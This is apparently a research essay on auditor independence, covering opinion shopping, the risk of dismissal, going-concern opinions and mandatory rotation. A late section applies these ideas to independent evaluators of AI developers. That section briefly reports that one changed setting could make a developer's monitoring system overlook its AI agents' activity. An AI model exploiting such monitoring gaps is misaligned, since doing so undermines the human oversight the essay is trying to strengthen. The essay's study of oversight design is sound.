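Investors seem to have approved of dismissals that followed more severe restatements. When a company replaced its auditor with one of similar size, its share price rose by 5.9% on news of the dismissal if the restatement was more severe, compared with 0.6% if it was less severe.

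The risk of dismissal after a restatement gives auditors a reason to be strict, but a weaker one at the largest firms. Hennes and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to be dismissed after more severe restatements, but mainly when the auditor was outside the Big Four. Among Big Four clients, larger and more complex companies were less likely to dismiss their auditors. The researchers attributed this to the cost of switching and the shortage of suitable replacements. The same obstacles presumably protect a Big Four auditor that issues an unwelcome opinion.

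The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) reports that 29% of companies with serious restatements between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors in the year before the announcement. Those changes cannot be a response to the published restatement. In some cases, a new auditor may have found an error that the old one had missed.

Serious restatements are also rare, at around 3% a year in the same data. Auditors often never have to answer for a lenient opinion, but clients learn of an adverse one immediately.

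### How large is the risk?

The overall rate at which companies changed auditors was 8% to 13% a year between 2005 and 2024, with an average of 11%, according to the PCAOB. Colorado State's summary gives a lower figure of about 5%. Both figures cover changes of any kind, while the 4.3% that Lennox found for 1996 to 1998 covers only dismissals.

Even if a going-concern opinion tripled the 11% rate, two thirds of auditors would still keep the client the following year, excluding clients that fail. The dismissal rate is a better starting point for estimating retaliation, but it includes healthy companies, and troubled ones probably dismiss auditors more often regardless of the opinion.

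If a warning tripled the chance of dismissal from 4.3% to about 13%, the auditor in the earlier example, whose client is worth $758,000, would expect to lose about $65,000 from the increase. With a $2 million penalty for exposure, softening the opinion would pay only if the chance of exposure was below about 3.3%, less than half the 7.6% in the original example. The tripling is my assumption, and the 3.3% threshold changes in proportion to the assumed increase in the chance of dismissal.

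The risk may also have fallen in the United States since Sarbanes-Oxley gave independent audit committees the power to appoint and dismiss auditors. Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors after SOX*, analysed 2,393 post-reform observations and reported fewer dismissals following an unfavourable opinion.

However, looking only at companies that received a warning leaves out the auditors who were too worried to give one. Öhman found that only 555 of the 2,547 Swedish companies that went bankrupt in 2010 had received a going-concern warning in their last audit report. Yet 990 of the bankrupt companies had both made a loss and had debts greater than their assets in the year before. Öhman took this as a sign that auditors sometimes avoid reporting problems they have strong evidence of.

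Auditors who gave no warning may have feared losing the client, but they may also have misjudged the company or believed in its rescue plan. Auditors who earned higher fees were more likely to warn, which would be surprising if they were mainly protecting their income. Öhman attributes this to higher fees paying for a more thorough audit.

A going-concern opinion probably makes an audit firm moderately more likely to lose the client, though most clients that survive probably stay for at least another year. A large firm can absorb the loss of one client fairly easily. The risk is more serious for a small firm with few clients, or for a partner whose career depends on the account.

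## Do companies get a better opinion by switching auditors, or by threatening to?

Replacing an auditor helps a company avoid a going-concern opinion only if the new auditor gives a milder one, which early research suggested was rare. Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies that switched auditors after a qualified opinion were no less likely to receive another qualified opinion than companies that kept their auditor (cited in Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024, *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*). Several studies in the 1990s also found no improvement.

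More recent figures look much the same at first sight. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) covers 30,333 annual observations of US companies from 2004 onwards. Among companies that had received a going-concern opinion the year before, 84% of those that kept their auditor received another, compared with 82% of those that switched. Among companies with a clean opinion the year before, about 11% of those that switched received a going-concern opinion, compared with 5% of those that stayed.

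Opinion shopping means choosing, replacing or keeping an auditor in order to get a more favourable opinion. Judging by these figures, it hardly works.

The comparison is misleading, though, because companies that switch may be in a different financial condition from those that stay. Suppose 100 companies received a warning last year, and each has a 60% chance of another if it keeps its auditor and a 45% chance if it switches. All 100 switch, and about 45 receive another warning. Another 100 companies also received warnings last year, but their finances have since improved. They keep their auditors, and 45 receive another warning. A researcher who compares the two groups finds a rate of 45% in both and concludes that switching has no effect, even though the companies that switched avoided about 15 warnings.

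Measuring the benefit of switching requires knowing what opinion the old auditor would have given, which nobody observes after the switch. The early studies also overlooked companies that considered switching but stayed because they decided a new auditor would be no more lenient.

### Lennox's method

In 2000, Clive Lennox published a way to estimate the missing opinion. Lennox used it again two years later in the US study of 828 dismissals described above. It has three steps:

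1. Build a statistical model of audit opinions, using companies that switched and companies that didn't. The model estimates the chance of an unfavourable opinion from a company's profits, debts, size, growth and previous opinion, and from whether it has a new auditor. The effect of having a new auditor can vary with the other factors, since new auditors may be stricter with some companies and more lenient with others.
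2. Use the model to predict two probabilities for every company, one as if it had kept its auditor and one as if it had switched.
3. Subtract one from the other, and test whether companies with more to gain from switching were more likely to dismiss their auditor. This step also accounts for other common causes of dismissal, such as rapid growth or financial trouble.

The quantity in the last step is:

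predicted gain = chance of a warning if the auditor stays − chance of a warning after a switch

For the companies in the example, the predicted gain is 60% − 45%, or 15 percentage points. If companies shop for opinions, those with a gain of 15 points should dismiss their auditors more often than those with no gain. Companies with a negative gain, for which a new auditor would probably be stricter, should tend to keep their auditors. Lennox counts both responses as opinion shopping because in each case the company takes the option with the lower predicted risk.

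Lennox first applied the method to data on UK companies from 1988 to 1994. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to keep or switch auditors. When he left out the companies that kept their auditors, as earlier researchers had done, the evidence of opinion shopping disappeared.

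The US data for 1996 to 1998 gave a similar result. New auditors were more lenient than existing ones towards companies whose last opinion had been unfavourable, and somewhat stricter towards the rest. Companies were also more likely to dismiss their auditors when the predicted gain was larger.

Lennox classified 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, as opinion shopping. In those cases, switching lowered the predicted risk of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other 686, it raised the risk by 1.7 points. The average reduction across all 828 dismissals was therefore less than two points, which explains why researchers who studied all switches together had found so little effect.

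The suspected shoppers also dismissed their auditors later, on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for other companies. That late in the year, a company has a better idea of what its auditor is going to say. Lennox also suggested that the company may have wanted to give the new auditor less time to find problems, or may have needed longer to find a compliant one.

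Some companies were probably just trying to save money. Of the 163 that gave a reason for dismissing their auditor, 55 cited lower fees, the most common reason. But leaving out all 163 hardly changed the result.

The 17% figure is less reliable than the overall pattern. Lennox's rule counts any dismissal that lowers the predicted risk, however slightly, so it includes companies that wanted a cheaper audit and happened to lower that risk too. It leaves out companies that wanted a better opinion but chose badly.

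The method also doesn't reliably separate opinion shopping from anger at the auditor. The predicted gain depends heavily on last year's opinion, so a manager who dismisses an auditor purely out of resentment at a warning will often look like an opinion shopper. Choi and colleagues' version doesn't control for last year's opinion in the final step, so it can't separate the two motives. The difference hardly matters to the auditor, which loses the client over the warning either way.

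### Were the milder opinions wrong?

A milder opinion may also be correct. In Dye's model, a company replaces its auditor because it knows its prospects are better than the auditor thinks. If most companies that switch do so for this reason, their new auditors' clean opinions should turn out to be justified.

Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, tested this by checking which companies later failed or had to correct their accounts. They applied Lennox's method to about 3,560 distressed US companies over nine years. A company counted as distressed if it had made a loss or had negative operating cash flow that year, so many were probably in no danger of failing.

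By this measure, about 57% of the companies shopped for opinions, according to *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Accounting Association. Of the shoppers, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19% of the others.

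These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of opinion shopping. Most companies keep their auditor in any given year. If new auditors behaved as they did in Lennox's US data, a company with a clean opinion last year would usually have a lower predicted risk of a warning if it kept its auditor, so staying would count as shopping. A company that stayed after a warning would usually count as a non-shopper, and most such companies receive another warning. Shoppers would therefore have received fewer warnings even if no company had tried to influence an opinion.

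Chung and colleagues compared shoppers that switched auditors with shoppers that stayed, and found that the higher rate of missed failures came from those that switched. Companies that switched to get a better opinion also had to restate their accounts more often, while those that stayed because their current auditor was more likely to give a better opinion were no more likely to restate than non-shoppers.

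The companies that switched had more errors in their accounts. This is evidence that they weren't only replacing auditors who were too pessimistic, since that would not obviously explain the extra errors.

Chung and colleagues think new auditors are easier to pressure because they haven't yet earned back what they spent learning the client's business. The company may also push harder because it has gone to the trouble and expense of switching.

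New auditors' ignorance of the company could also be part of the explanation. In *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, Lennox found that switching made audit reports less accurate in the UK between 1987 and 1994 because it replaced established auditors with less well-informed ones. But this should happen after any switch, whereas Choi and colleagues found that companies that switched for a better opinion had worse audits afterwards than companies that switched for other reasons. They reported larger discretionary accruals, the part of profit that managers can most easily adjust, and restated their accounts more often.

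Choi and colleagues also found that companies that switched for a better opinion paid their new auditors more. They took this as a sign of impaired independence, reasoning that a company that just wants an auditor with a different view has no need to pay extra, while one that wants a less independent auditor may have to pay more to be a client worth keeping. They acknowledged that an auditor may also charge more for a client that is more likely to get it sued.

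Smaller audit firms seem to take on many of these clients. Desai and colleagues studied distressed US companies between 2004 and 2015 and found that opinion shopping after a going-concern opinion was more common among those that moved to firms outside the Big Four. In the 2019 study, firms that often accepted opinion shoppers also did poorer audits for their other clients, which makes it harder to blame the poor audits on pressure from any single company. Some firms may be less careful, and companies seeking a clean opinion may know which ones.

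Audit reform had no lasting effect on opinion shopping in these data. Opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, soon after the PCAOB began work, and then returned to its earlier level.

Companies may shop for lenient accounting as well as for a clean opinion. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) found that after switching auditors, companies more often changed their accounting estimates in ways that raised reported income. In *The impacts of aggressive accounting choices on auditor changes*, Chou, Lin and Lin (2025) found that US companies with aggressive accounting were more likely to switch when their last opinion had been favourable. These companies tended to dismiss their auditors, rather than have them resign, and to choose smaller firms. Studies of going-concern opinions alone would miss these cases.

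### Competition among auditors

A company can shop for an opinion only if it has other auditors to choose from. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) examines how competition affects opinions on internal controls. Auditors grade flaws in these controls by severity. If a "material weakness" remains at the end of the year, the auditor must issue a public adverse opinion. The auditor has to report a less serious "significant deficiency" only to management and the audit committee.

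The difference is partly a matter of judgment, and an auditor who chooses the lower grade does not make the problem public. Reported material weaknesses in the United States fell from 629 in the first year of the new reporting rules to 141 in 2011. Companies had improved their controls, but PCAOB inspectors also found that in 15% of the audits they examined over three years, the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on those controls.

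Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,846 annual observations of companies with Big Four auditors between 2005 and 2011. To measure competition, they compared an auditor's share of local audit fees with that of its closest rival, since a small gap suggests that the rival could easily take its clients. They also used a standard index of local market concentration.

Companies appeared to shop for clean internal control opinions, mainly where competition was strong. Companies that dismissed their auditors were more likely to be opinion shopping if they did so in the second half of the financial year. In highly competitive markets, these late dismissals were more common and much more likely to involve opinion shopping.

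These results suggest that competition between overseers can lower standards when the company under examination chooses the overseer, although competition is usually expected to raise them. The study can't rule out that cities with many competing auditors differ in other ways, but the explanation fits Magee and Tseng's point that a threat to switch is credible only when a replacement might take a different view.

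A 2011 study by Ettredge and others, cited by Newton and colleagues, found that companies with adverse internal control opinions dismissed their auditors more often and tended to choose higher-quality replacements. Some companies may dismiss an auditor to hide a weakness and others to show that they are fixing one, so an average across all of them can conceal both motives.

Newton and colleagues found no evidence of shopping for going-concern opinions after the 2002 reforms, which conflicts with the results of Chung and Desai. Newton and colleagues suggested that companies care more about internal control opinions because investors can often foresee financial trouble without an auditor's help. A simpler explanation is that the samples differed. Newton and colleagues studied only Big Four clients, which were larger and more profitable than average, and fewer than 1% of their observations included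 a going-concern opinion. The other researchers studied distressed companies and included smaller audit firms. A study of healthy companies could easily miss opinion shopping because so few of them are at risk of a going-concern opinion.

### Changing the partner or the office

A company can also try to get a different auditor without leaving its audit firm. Carl Bass was one of a small group of Arthur Andersen's most experienced accounting specialists. After he questioned some of Enron's accounting, Enron's managers pressured Andersen, and the firm took him off the account.

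Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, looked for opinion shopping in China, where the partners in charge must sign the audit report. Applying Lennox's method to 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012, they found that companies obtained better opinions by getting the partner replaced. The new partners were more likely to give clean opinions than the ones they replaced, and the companies' reported earnings were of lower quality.

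The tactic was more likely to work for clients that were economically important to the audit firm, and less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The second finding fits the idea that liability restrains auditors, because partners generally have more of their own money at risk in a partnership than in a corporation.

This combines the chilling and selection effects. The audit firm gives in because it fears losing the client, but it puts a more lenient partner in charge, so neither partner has to change their mind. The results may not apply to countries with stronger courts and regulators. The researchers chose China partly because auditors there faced little risk of lawsuits and partners in the same firm varied widely in strictness. In Spain, *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies got better opinions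 by changing audit firms but not by changing partners.

Moving to another office of the same firm seems more innocent. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) also used Lennox's method to study these moves in the United States from 2000 to 2017, and found that companies avoided going-concern opinions by switching offices. But success was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, which were less likely to deserve a warning. They tended to choose offices that rarely warned companies that went on to survive, and their earnings quality was better afterwards than that of companies that failed to get a better opinion.

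This is close to what Dye's model predicts. *Smith School of Business' Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, an account from the school where Hou works, adds that the companies were more likely to choose larger offices with relevant expertise. Staying within one firm probably also limits how favorable an opinion a company can get, because the new office shares the old one's reputation and can presumably see its work.

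Other companies switch for reasons unrelated to the opinion. *Auditor changes and tendering* draws on interviews with the finance directors of 12 listed UK companies that had recently changed auditors or invited bids for the work. They mostly cited changes within their own company, the staff assigned to the audit, and the auditor's competence, more than fees. A finance director who switched to get a better opinion is unlikely to admit it to an interviewer, so the interviews are better evidence that other reasons exist than that this one is rare.

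### Do auditors warn less when they have more to lose?

All of these studies are about companies choosing between auditors or partners. To test whether auditors soften their own judgments, researchers have mostly checked whether auditors give fewer warnings to clients that pay them more, other things being equal.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested this in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, soon after US companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors. They found no significant link between how readily auditors issued going-concern opinions and the fees they received, whether for audits, for other services such as consulting, or in total. The results held when the researchers took unexpectedly high fees into account. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed what auditors could gain by giving in to clients.

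*Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* found that auditors who earned higher audit fees were more likely to issue going-concern opinions, but found no effect of non-audit fees. *Does Size Matter?* compared clients within local offices and found that larger clients were more likely to receive warnings. Comparing clients within an office is a better test than comparing them across a whole firm, because a client that hardly matters to a national firm may provide much of one office's income.

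*Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, a later study by Biswas, Griffin and Lont, found that higher non-audit fees reduced the share of going-concern opinions around the time of the 2002 reforms. Its method was designed to reduce measurement error in fees, which tends to make a real effect look smaller. The earlier finding of no effect may therefore have come partly from noisy data.

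In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher non-audit fees issued fewer going-concern opinions, as regulators had said, but also made fewer reporting errors, as the profession had said. A reporting error is an opinion that did not match what later happened to the company. Leniency alone would not easily explain this result, because it should make auditors miss more failures. Auditors who also do consulting work may know the client better and so give fewer unnecessary warnings.

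This question is hard to answer partly because fees are a poor measure of what an auditor would lose if a client left. Suppose one client pays $500,000 a year and another pays $200,000. The auditor's annual costs, including what its staff could earn elsewhere, are $480,000 for the first client and $120,000 for the second. Losing the first would cost the auditor $20,000 a year and losing the second $80,000, so a researcher who ranked the clients by fees would put them in the wrong order.

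Any leniency toward high-paying clients may also be hard to detect. Troubled companies often pay more because they need more audit work, and they are also more likely to deserve a warning. If auditors gave in a little to their best-paying clients, those clients might still receive as many warnings as anyone else. The studies try to account for companies' financial condition, but they can only use what companies disclose.

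On balance, the fee studies make a large chilling effect on going-concern opinions unlikely if the effect grows with fees, but they could easily miss a moderate effect.

### When the threat is enough

A successful threat is hard to detect because the company keeps its auditor. The company with a 60% chance of a warning from its current auditor and a 45% chance from a new one could threaten to leave. The auditor may then soften its judgment just enough to keep the client, which lowers the chance of a warning to 45% and removes the company's reason to switch.

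If this happens often, a researcher using Lennox's method will estimate that companies of this kind have a 45% chance of a warning whether they stay or switch. The predicted gain from switching is zero, so the researcher finds no opinion shopping. Yet across 100 such companies, the threat has prevented 15 warnings, as many as if they had all changed auditors. Choi and colleagues note in a footnote that the threat of a switch may influence auditors who fear dismissal.

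The method is therefore much better at detecting selection than chilling, because it compares old auditors with new ones and can't show what the old ones would have said if their position had been secure. A strong chilling effect could even make selection look weaker, because only companies whose auditors refuse to give a better opinion would still need to switch.

The companies in the 2019 study that kept a favourable auditor provide some indirect evidence against chilling. If their auditors had been giving in to threats, these companies should have had more missed failures and restatements, and they did not. But Chung and colleagues classified the companies by predicted risk and had no record of which ones had made threats, so the group probably included many that never pressured their auditors.

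Before Enron collapsed, only 40% of bankrupt US companies had received a going-concern opinion, and afterwards the share rose to 70%, according to a 2005 study by Geiger and others that Desai and colleagues cite. Auditors evidently could have warned more often before the collapse, but the rise doesn't show that fear of dismissal had held them back. After Enron, auditors faced closer scrutiny and had good reason to worry about lawsuits, and around the same time Congress gave audit committees the power to dismiss them. Some auditors may also have become too cautious and issued going-concern opinions to sound companies.

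With observational data, the most convincing test would come from a change that made auditors easier or harder to remove but did not affect their clients' finances or the penalties for a missed failure. Legal reforms rarely change only one of these things. Researchers can deliberately change just one in an experiment, as they did with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

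## Does forcing auditors to rotate make them more willing to object?

One way to weaken the threat of removal is to make the auditor's departure certain. Under mandatory rotation, the law limits how long an audit firm, or a partner within it, may serve the same client. An auditor in its last permitted year has no renewal to lose, so it should be freer to issue a warning. It also knows that another firm will soon take over and may find problems it let through.

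In Italy's original scheme, a listed company appointed an audit firm for three years, could renew the appointment twice, and then had to change firms. Suppose the auditor from the earlier examples works under that scheme, with the same $200,000 yearly profit and $2 million penalty, and a warning makes it 20 percentage points more likely to lose the next renewal. If it would otherwise stay for all nine years, it has less to gain from softening its judgment as each renewal passes:

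| When the auditor reports | Future profit at stake | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3, with six more years possible | $871,000 | 8.7% |
| Year 6, with three more years possible | $497,000 | 5.0% |
| Year 9, the last | None | Never pays |

The protection comes late. In year 3, this auditor has more to lose than the one in the original example, whose threshold was 7.6%, because it expects to keep the client longer.

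### What a time limit leaves in place

Even when rotation is mandatory, a client can threaten to replace its auditor before the rotation limit, unless the law guarantees the auditor's term. Italy introduced such a guarantee in 2006, when it replaced renewable three-year terms with a single nine-year term. During that term, a client cannot punish an auditor for a warning by declining to renew its contract. But the guarantee also protects incompetent auditors, and a company that must keep its auditor for nine years has more reason to choose a lenient one at the start.

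An auditor in its last year may still hope to sell the client other services. Independence rules restrict consulting for audit clients, so a firm that gives up an audit can compete for work it previously had to refuse. According to the European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025), firms that audit Europe's "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, earn on average 67% of their revenue from services other than auditing. Suppose the auditor in the example hopes for consulting work worth $300,000 in profit, and a warning would cut its chance of winning that work from 50% to 20%. Warning would cost it $90,000 on average, so softening would pay if the chance of exposure was below 4.5%, a threshold nearly as high as the one in year 6.

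A new auditor also knows less about the client, and it cannot object to a problem it hasn't noticed.

Economists' models differ on the overall effect of rotation, according to *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta. Lu and Sivaramakrishnan predicted that auditors facing rotation would start out permissive and grow stricter. Elitzur and Falk predicted that the planned quality of audits would fall over time and be lowest in the final period, presumably because careful work no longer earns a renewal. Gietzmann and Sen concluded that rotation is worth its costs only in markets where a few clients matter a great deal to each auditor.

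### Changing the firm or only the partner

Partner rotation is a milder measure than firm rotation. The partner has less at stake, because the account will soon pass to a colleague anyway, but the audit firm keeps the client and so has the same profits to lose. It can also reassign a partner who upsets the client. A new partner may be reluctant to expose a colleague's mistake, out of a loyalty that a rival firm would not have.

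The evidence on partners, as Cameran and colleagues summarise it, is mixed. In China, Firth and others found that compulsory partner rotation improved audit opinions in regions with weak legal institutions. In Australia, where partners did not yet have to rotate, Carey and Simnett found signs that a partner's long service harmed audit opinions, but no sign that it harmed the quality of the accounts. Research in Taiwan, both before and after partner rotation became compulsory, linked longer service to better accounts.

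### Where rotation is compulsory

The United States requires audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the account after five years, and SEC rules bar them from returning for another five. In 2011, the PCAOB asked for comments on firm rotation, including whether to require it only after relationships of more than ten years. Many companies and audit firms objected. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the PCAOB dropped the idea the following year.

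The European Union requires both audit firms and their main partners to rotate. Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in 2016, generally limits an audit firm to ten years with the same public interest entity, followed by a four-year gap. Member states may set a shorter limit. They may also extend the ten years to 20 if the company invites competing bids for the audit, or to 24 if it appoints two firms to audit jointly. The main partners must leave the audit after seven years.

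The regulation guarantees auditors very little in return. A first appointment can be as short as one year, though some countries set a longer minimum, such as two years in Portugal.

The extension could make auditors more vulnerable. If a company invites bids in year ten, the existing auditor can compete for up to ten more years of work, worth about $1.2 million in the example. Suppose a warning would lower its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Softening the warning would then be profitable if the chance of exposure was below 12.3%, a higher threshold than in the original example, which had no rotation. Germany withdrew its extension in 2021, after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose auditor had approved false accounts for years.

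The EU limits remain in force. The Commission held a consultation in April 2026, but it concerned how national regulators supervise auditors, according to Forvis Mazars' *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?* (2026).

South Africa's audit regulator tried to introduce firm rotation without new legislation. In 2017, it published a rule limiting audit firms to ten years with a client, followed by a five-year gap, to take effect in April 2023. It blamed accounting scandals partly on long relationships between companies and auditors, some of which had lasted between 80 and 114 years.

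In *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board* (2023), South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal struck down the rule requiring companies to rotate audit firms, weeks after it took effect. The court held that the law let the regulator set professional standards, but that a restriction on which firms companies could appoint was not such a standard. It did not decide whether rotation works. Kgwete's *A lost opportunity to reaffirm and strengthen the powers of the audit profession's watchdog* (2026) argues that the court gave too little weight to the regulator's duty to protect the public. A separate five-year limit on individual auditors still applies.

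The regulator told The Accountant that 91% of listed companies had changed audit firms by the time of the judgment. Their new auditors may have looked at the accounts with fresh eyes, but they no longer had a fixed end date, which would have freed them from worrying about renewal.

### Going-concern opinions in Spain

Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009), in *Does mandatory audit firms rotation enhance auditor independence?*, tested whether a rotation rule made Spanish auditors more likely to issue going-concern opinions to distressed companies. Spain adopted a nine-year limit in 1988 and repealed it in 1995. The researchers compared opinions from 1991 to 1994, while the rule existed, with opinions from 1995 to 2000, and found no significant evidence that the rule had made a difference.

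We can learn little from this result about auditors who are about to leave, because the rule never forced anyone to rotate. *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*, by Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues, establishes this from congressional hearings, newspapers and other documents. The nine-year limit was adopted in 1988, so it could not have forced a change before 1997. Even in 1994, an auditor had at least three years of possible profits to protect, and may have doubted that the limit would survive. The result also comes from comparing different years, and Spain was in recession for part of the earlier period.

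### Two readings of the Italian evidence

Italian companies had to change audit firms. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) studied non-financial companies listed there between 1985 and 2004, when auditors' appointments still had to be renewed every three years. They expected auditors to be strictest in their third and last term.

The main measure was abnormal working capital accruals, which are unusual changes in items such as unpaid bills and unsold stock that can make profits look better than they are. The accounts were more cautious in the auditor's last term than in the previous two. Companies also recognised losses sooner, and investors seemed to put more trust in reported earnings.

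Accounts were more cautious in auditors' last term, as we would expect if the fear of losing a renewal makes auditors less willing to object. But cautious accounts are only indirect evidence that auditors objected more, and auditors in their last term had also had at least six years to learn about the company, which could also explain the caution.

*Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, published a year earlier by Cameran, Marra and colleagues, drew the opposite lesson from a similar pattern. It found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation than in later years. It concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation, because rotation repeatedly replaces an experienced auditor with a new one.

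Disciplinary records fit the view that new auditors make more mistakes. Italy's markets regulator can suspend audit partners when it suspects them of breaking auditing standards. Between 1992 and 2004, 58% of those suspensions involved auditors in their first three-year term, and the share fell with each later term. If experience made no difference and most companies kept their auditor for nine years, about a third of suspensions would have come in the first term. But new auditors might also have been more afraid of losing the client, so these figures don't rule out the possibility that fear made them less willing to object.

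Italy's 2006 reform makes it possible to test whether early audits were weaker because auditors feared not being renewed or because they didn't yet know the client. The reform guaranteed auditors nine years, so they no longer needed to worry about renewal in their first few years, but they still had to learn about the client. If early audits then became as strict as later ones, fear was probably the main problem. If they remained weaker, the main problem was probably inexperience.

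Research on voluntary changes of auditor gives some support to the inexperience explanation. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that US companies entering bankruptcy were less likely to have received a going-concern opinion if their auditor was relatively new. Knechel and Vanstraelen found no such link among bankrupt private companies in Belgium, but they found some evidence that long-serving auditors issued fewer of these opinions to companies that survived. Because none of these auditors faced a fixed end date, the studies can show what a company loses when it changes auditors, but not whether auditors are more willing to object in a final term.

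ICAS, the professional body for Scottish accountants, reviewed the earlier evidence and called it inconclusive. It found some evidence that rotation makes auditors look more independent, but most research did not find that it improved their audits.

### Costs and competition

Rotation is expensive for auditors and their clients. Cameran, Marra and colleagues found that new auditors in Italy charged 16% less than normal in their first year while working 17% more hours, so their income per hour was about 28% below normal (0.84 / 1.17 = 0.72). Later fees were abnormally high and more than made up for the discount.

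This resembles the low-balling in DeAngelo's theory, and under rotation it happens again with each new firm. A time limit without a guaranteed term may therefore leave an auditor most vulnerable early on, when it knows least about the client and has not yet recovered its initial loss.

One aim of the EU reform was to increase competition in a market dominated by the Big Four. *A decade of EU audit reform*, from the capital markets research institute ECMI, reports that the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly and that the market remains concentrated. This doesn't show that rotation caused the decline. But a large company that must leave one of the Big Four may have only three realistic replacements, and some of those may be ineligible because they already do its consulting.

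Concentration in the audit market may help auditors who object. Opinion shopping on internal controls was mainly a problem in competitive markets, so a shortage of alternatives could make a company's threat to leave less credible. But compulsory rotation makes every company look for a new auditor at regular intervals, and the company can then choose a lenient one without having to explain why it dropped the old one.

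The reform is a poor test of whether rotation makes auditors more willing to object. According to EUbusiness, it introduced rotation but also required more informative audit reports and strengthened regulators and penalties. Any of these changes could explain any increase in warnings from European auditors. The extensions also leave many auditors far from their final year.

### Rotating evaluators inside AI developers

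Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators who work inside AI developers could rotate between reviews, with a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. They treat both measures as optional. At a minimum, they want evaluators to control what their reports say, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on their findings.

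Charnock and colleagues see rotation mainly as a way to keep evaluators from growing too close to the developer's staff. It would do less about the threat of removal, a weakness it shares with the rotation of audit partners. If METR, for example, sent different people to each review at Anthropic, METR itself would still risk losing access after a harsh report.

Rotating whole organisations would remove an assessor's hope of renewal, but the developer would probably choose the replacement and could pick a more lenient one. Where assessment is voluntary, the developer could also choose not to replace the assessor. A time limit without a guaranteed term might even help a developer remove a critic, since the developer could describe the removal as routine rotation.

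A guaranteed term, like Italy's after 2006, seems more useful. A developer could promise an evaluator access for two years, or for its next five major models, whatever the evaluator finds. Agreeing on access rights in advance, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, would give some of this protection because it makes it harder for a developer to restrict access during a review. But they also mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before publication, as one way to manage its legal and reputational risks. Such a clause would remove much of the protection, because the developer could withdraw as soon as it learned of an adverse finding.

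Rotation would also use up scarce expertise. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that it disrupts continuity and works only if there are enough evaluators. They warn separately that excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical because so few people have the relevant skills. METR found that changing a single setting could cause Anthropic's monitoring system to overlook the activity of the company's AI agents. It described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator new to the company could easily miss such a flaw.

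For this reason, rotation is hard to combine with the continuous assessments that Charnock et al. prefer, in which evaluators build up knowledge of a developer over time. Charnock et al. suggest that where there are too few people to rotate, the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer should periodically review the findings. This could catch an evaluator who has become too sympathetic, but the reviewers risk losing the same access.

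AI developers' systems change quickly, so an evaluator's knowledge may go out of date sooner than an auditor's, and rotation would then sacrifice less useful knowledge. Gietzmann and Sen's model also offers some support for rotation, since each AI evaluator depends on only a few developers. But there are few evaluators, so rotation might just move the same organisations between developers.

Cooling-off periods are meant to reduce the temptation to please a future employer. US law already imposes a one-year ban on some senior bank examiners taking paid work at banks they examined. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make a developer's job offer less valuable as a reward for leniency, though it could also make evaluators harder to recruit.

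A cooling-off period could also make removal more frightening. Suppose an evaluator earns $250,000 a year and could earn $400,000 at a developer. Without a cooling-off period, removal need not hurt them financially, provided another developer would hire them. If the rules bar them from every developer for a year and their best alternative pays $150,000, removal costs them $100,000 in that year.

Charnock and colleagues include competitors in the cooling-off period partly to protect trade secrets. If independence were the only goal, barring evaluators from joining the developer they assessed would remove the main temptation and leave other jobs open. If the bar has to cover competitors too, paying evaluators while they wait would reduce the fear of removal that the wider bar adds, but the money should come from someone other than the developer they judged.

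## Does having to justify a dismissal protect the auditor?

Rotation is meant to protect auditors by limiting how much a client is worth to them. Lawmakers have also tried to make it harder for clients to dismiss their auditors. US companies must announce that their auditor has left, EU law requires proper grounds for a dismissal, and the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave the decision to independent directors. Companies still choose their own auditor under all of these rules, but the rules are meant to make an adverse judgment less likely to lead to the auditor's removal.

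### What a US company has to announce

A US public company must file a Form 8-K notice within four business days when it dismisses its auditor, or when the auditor resigns or declines to stand for re-election. Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the company cannot leave the disclosure until its next quarterly or annual report.

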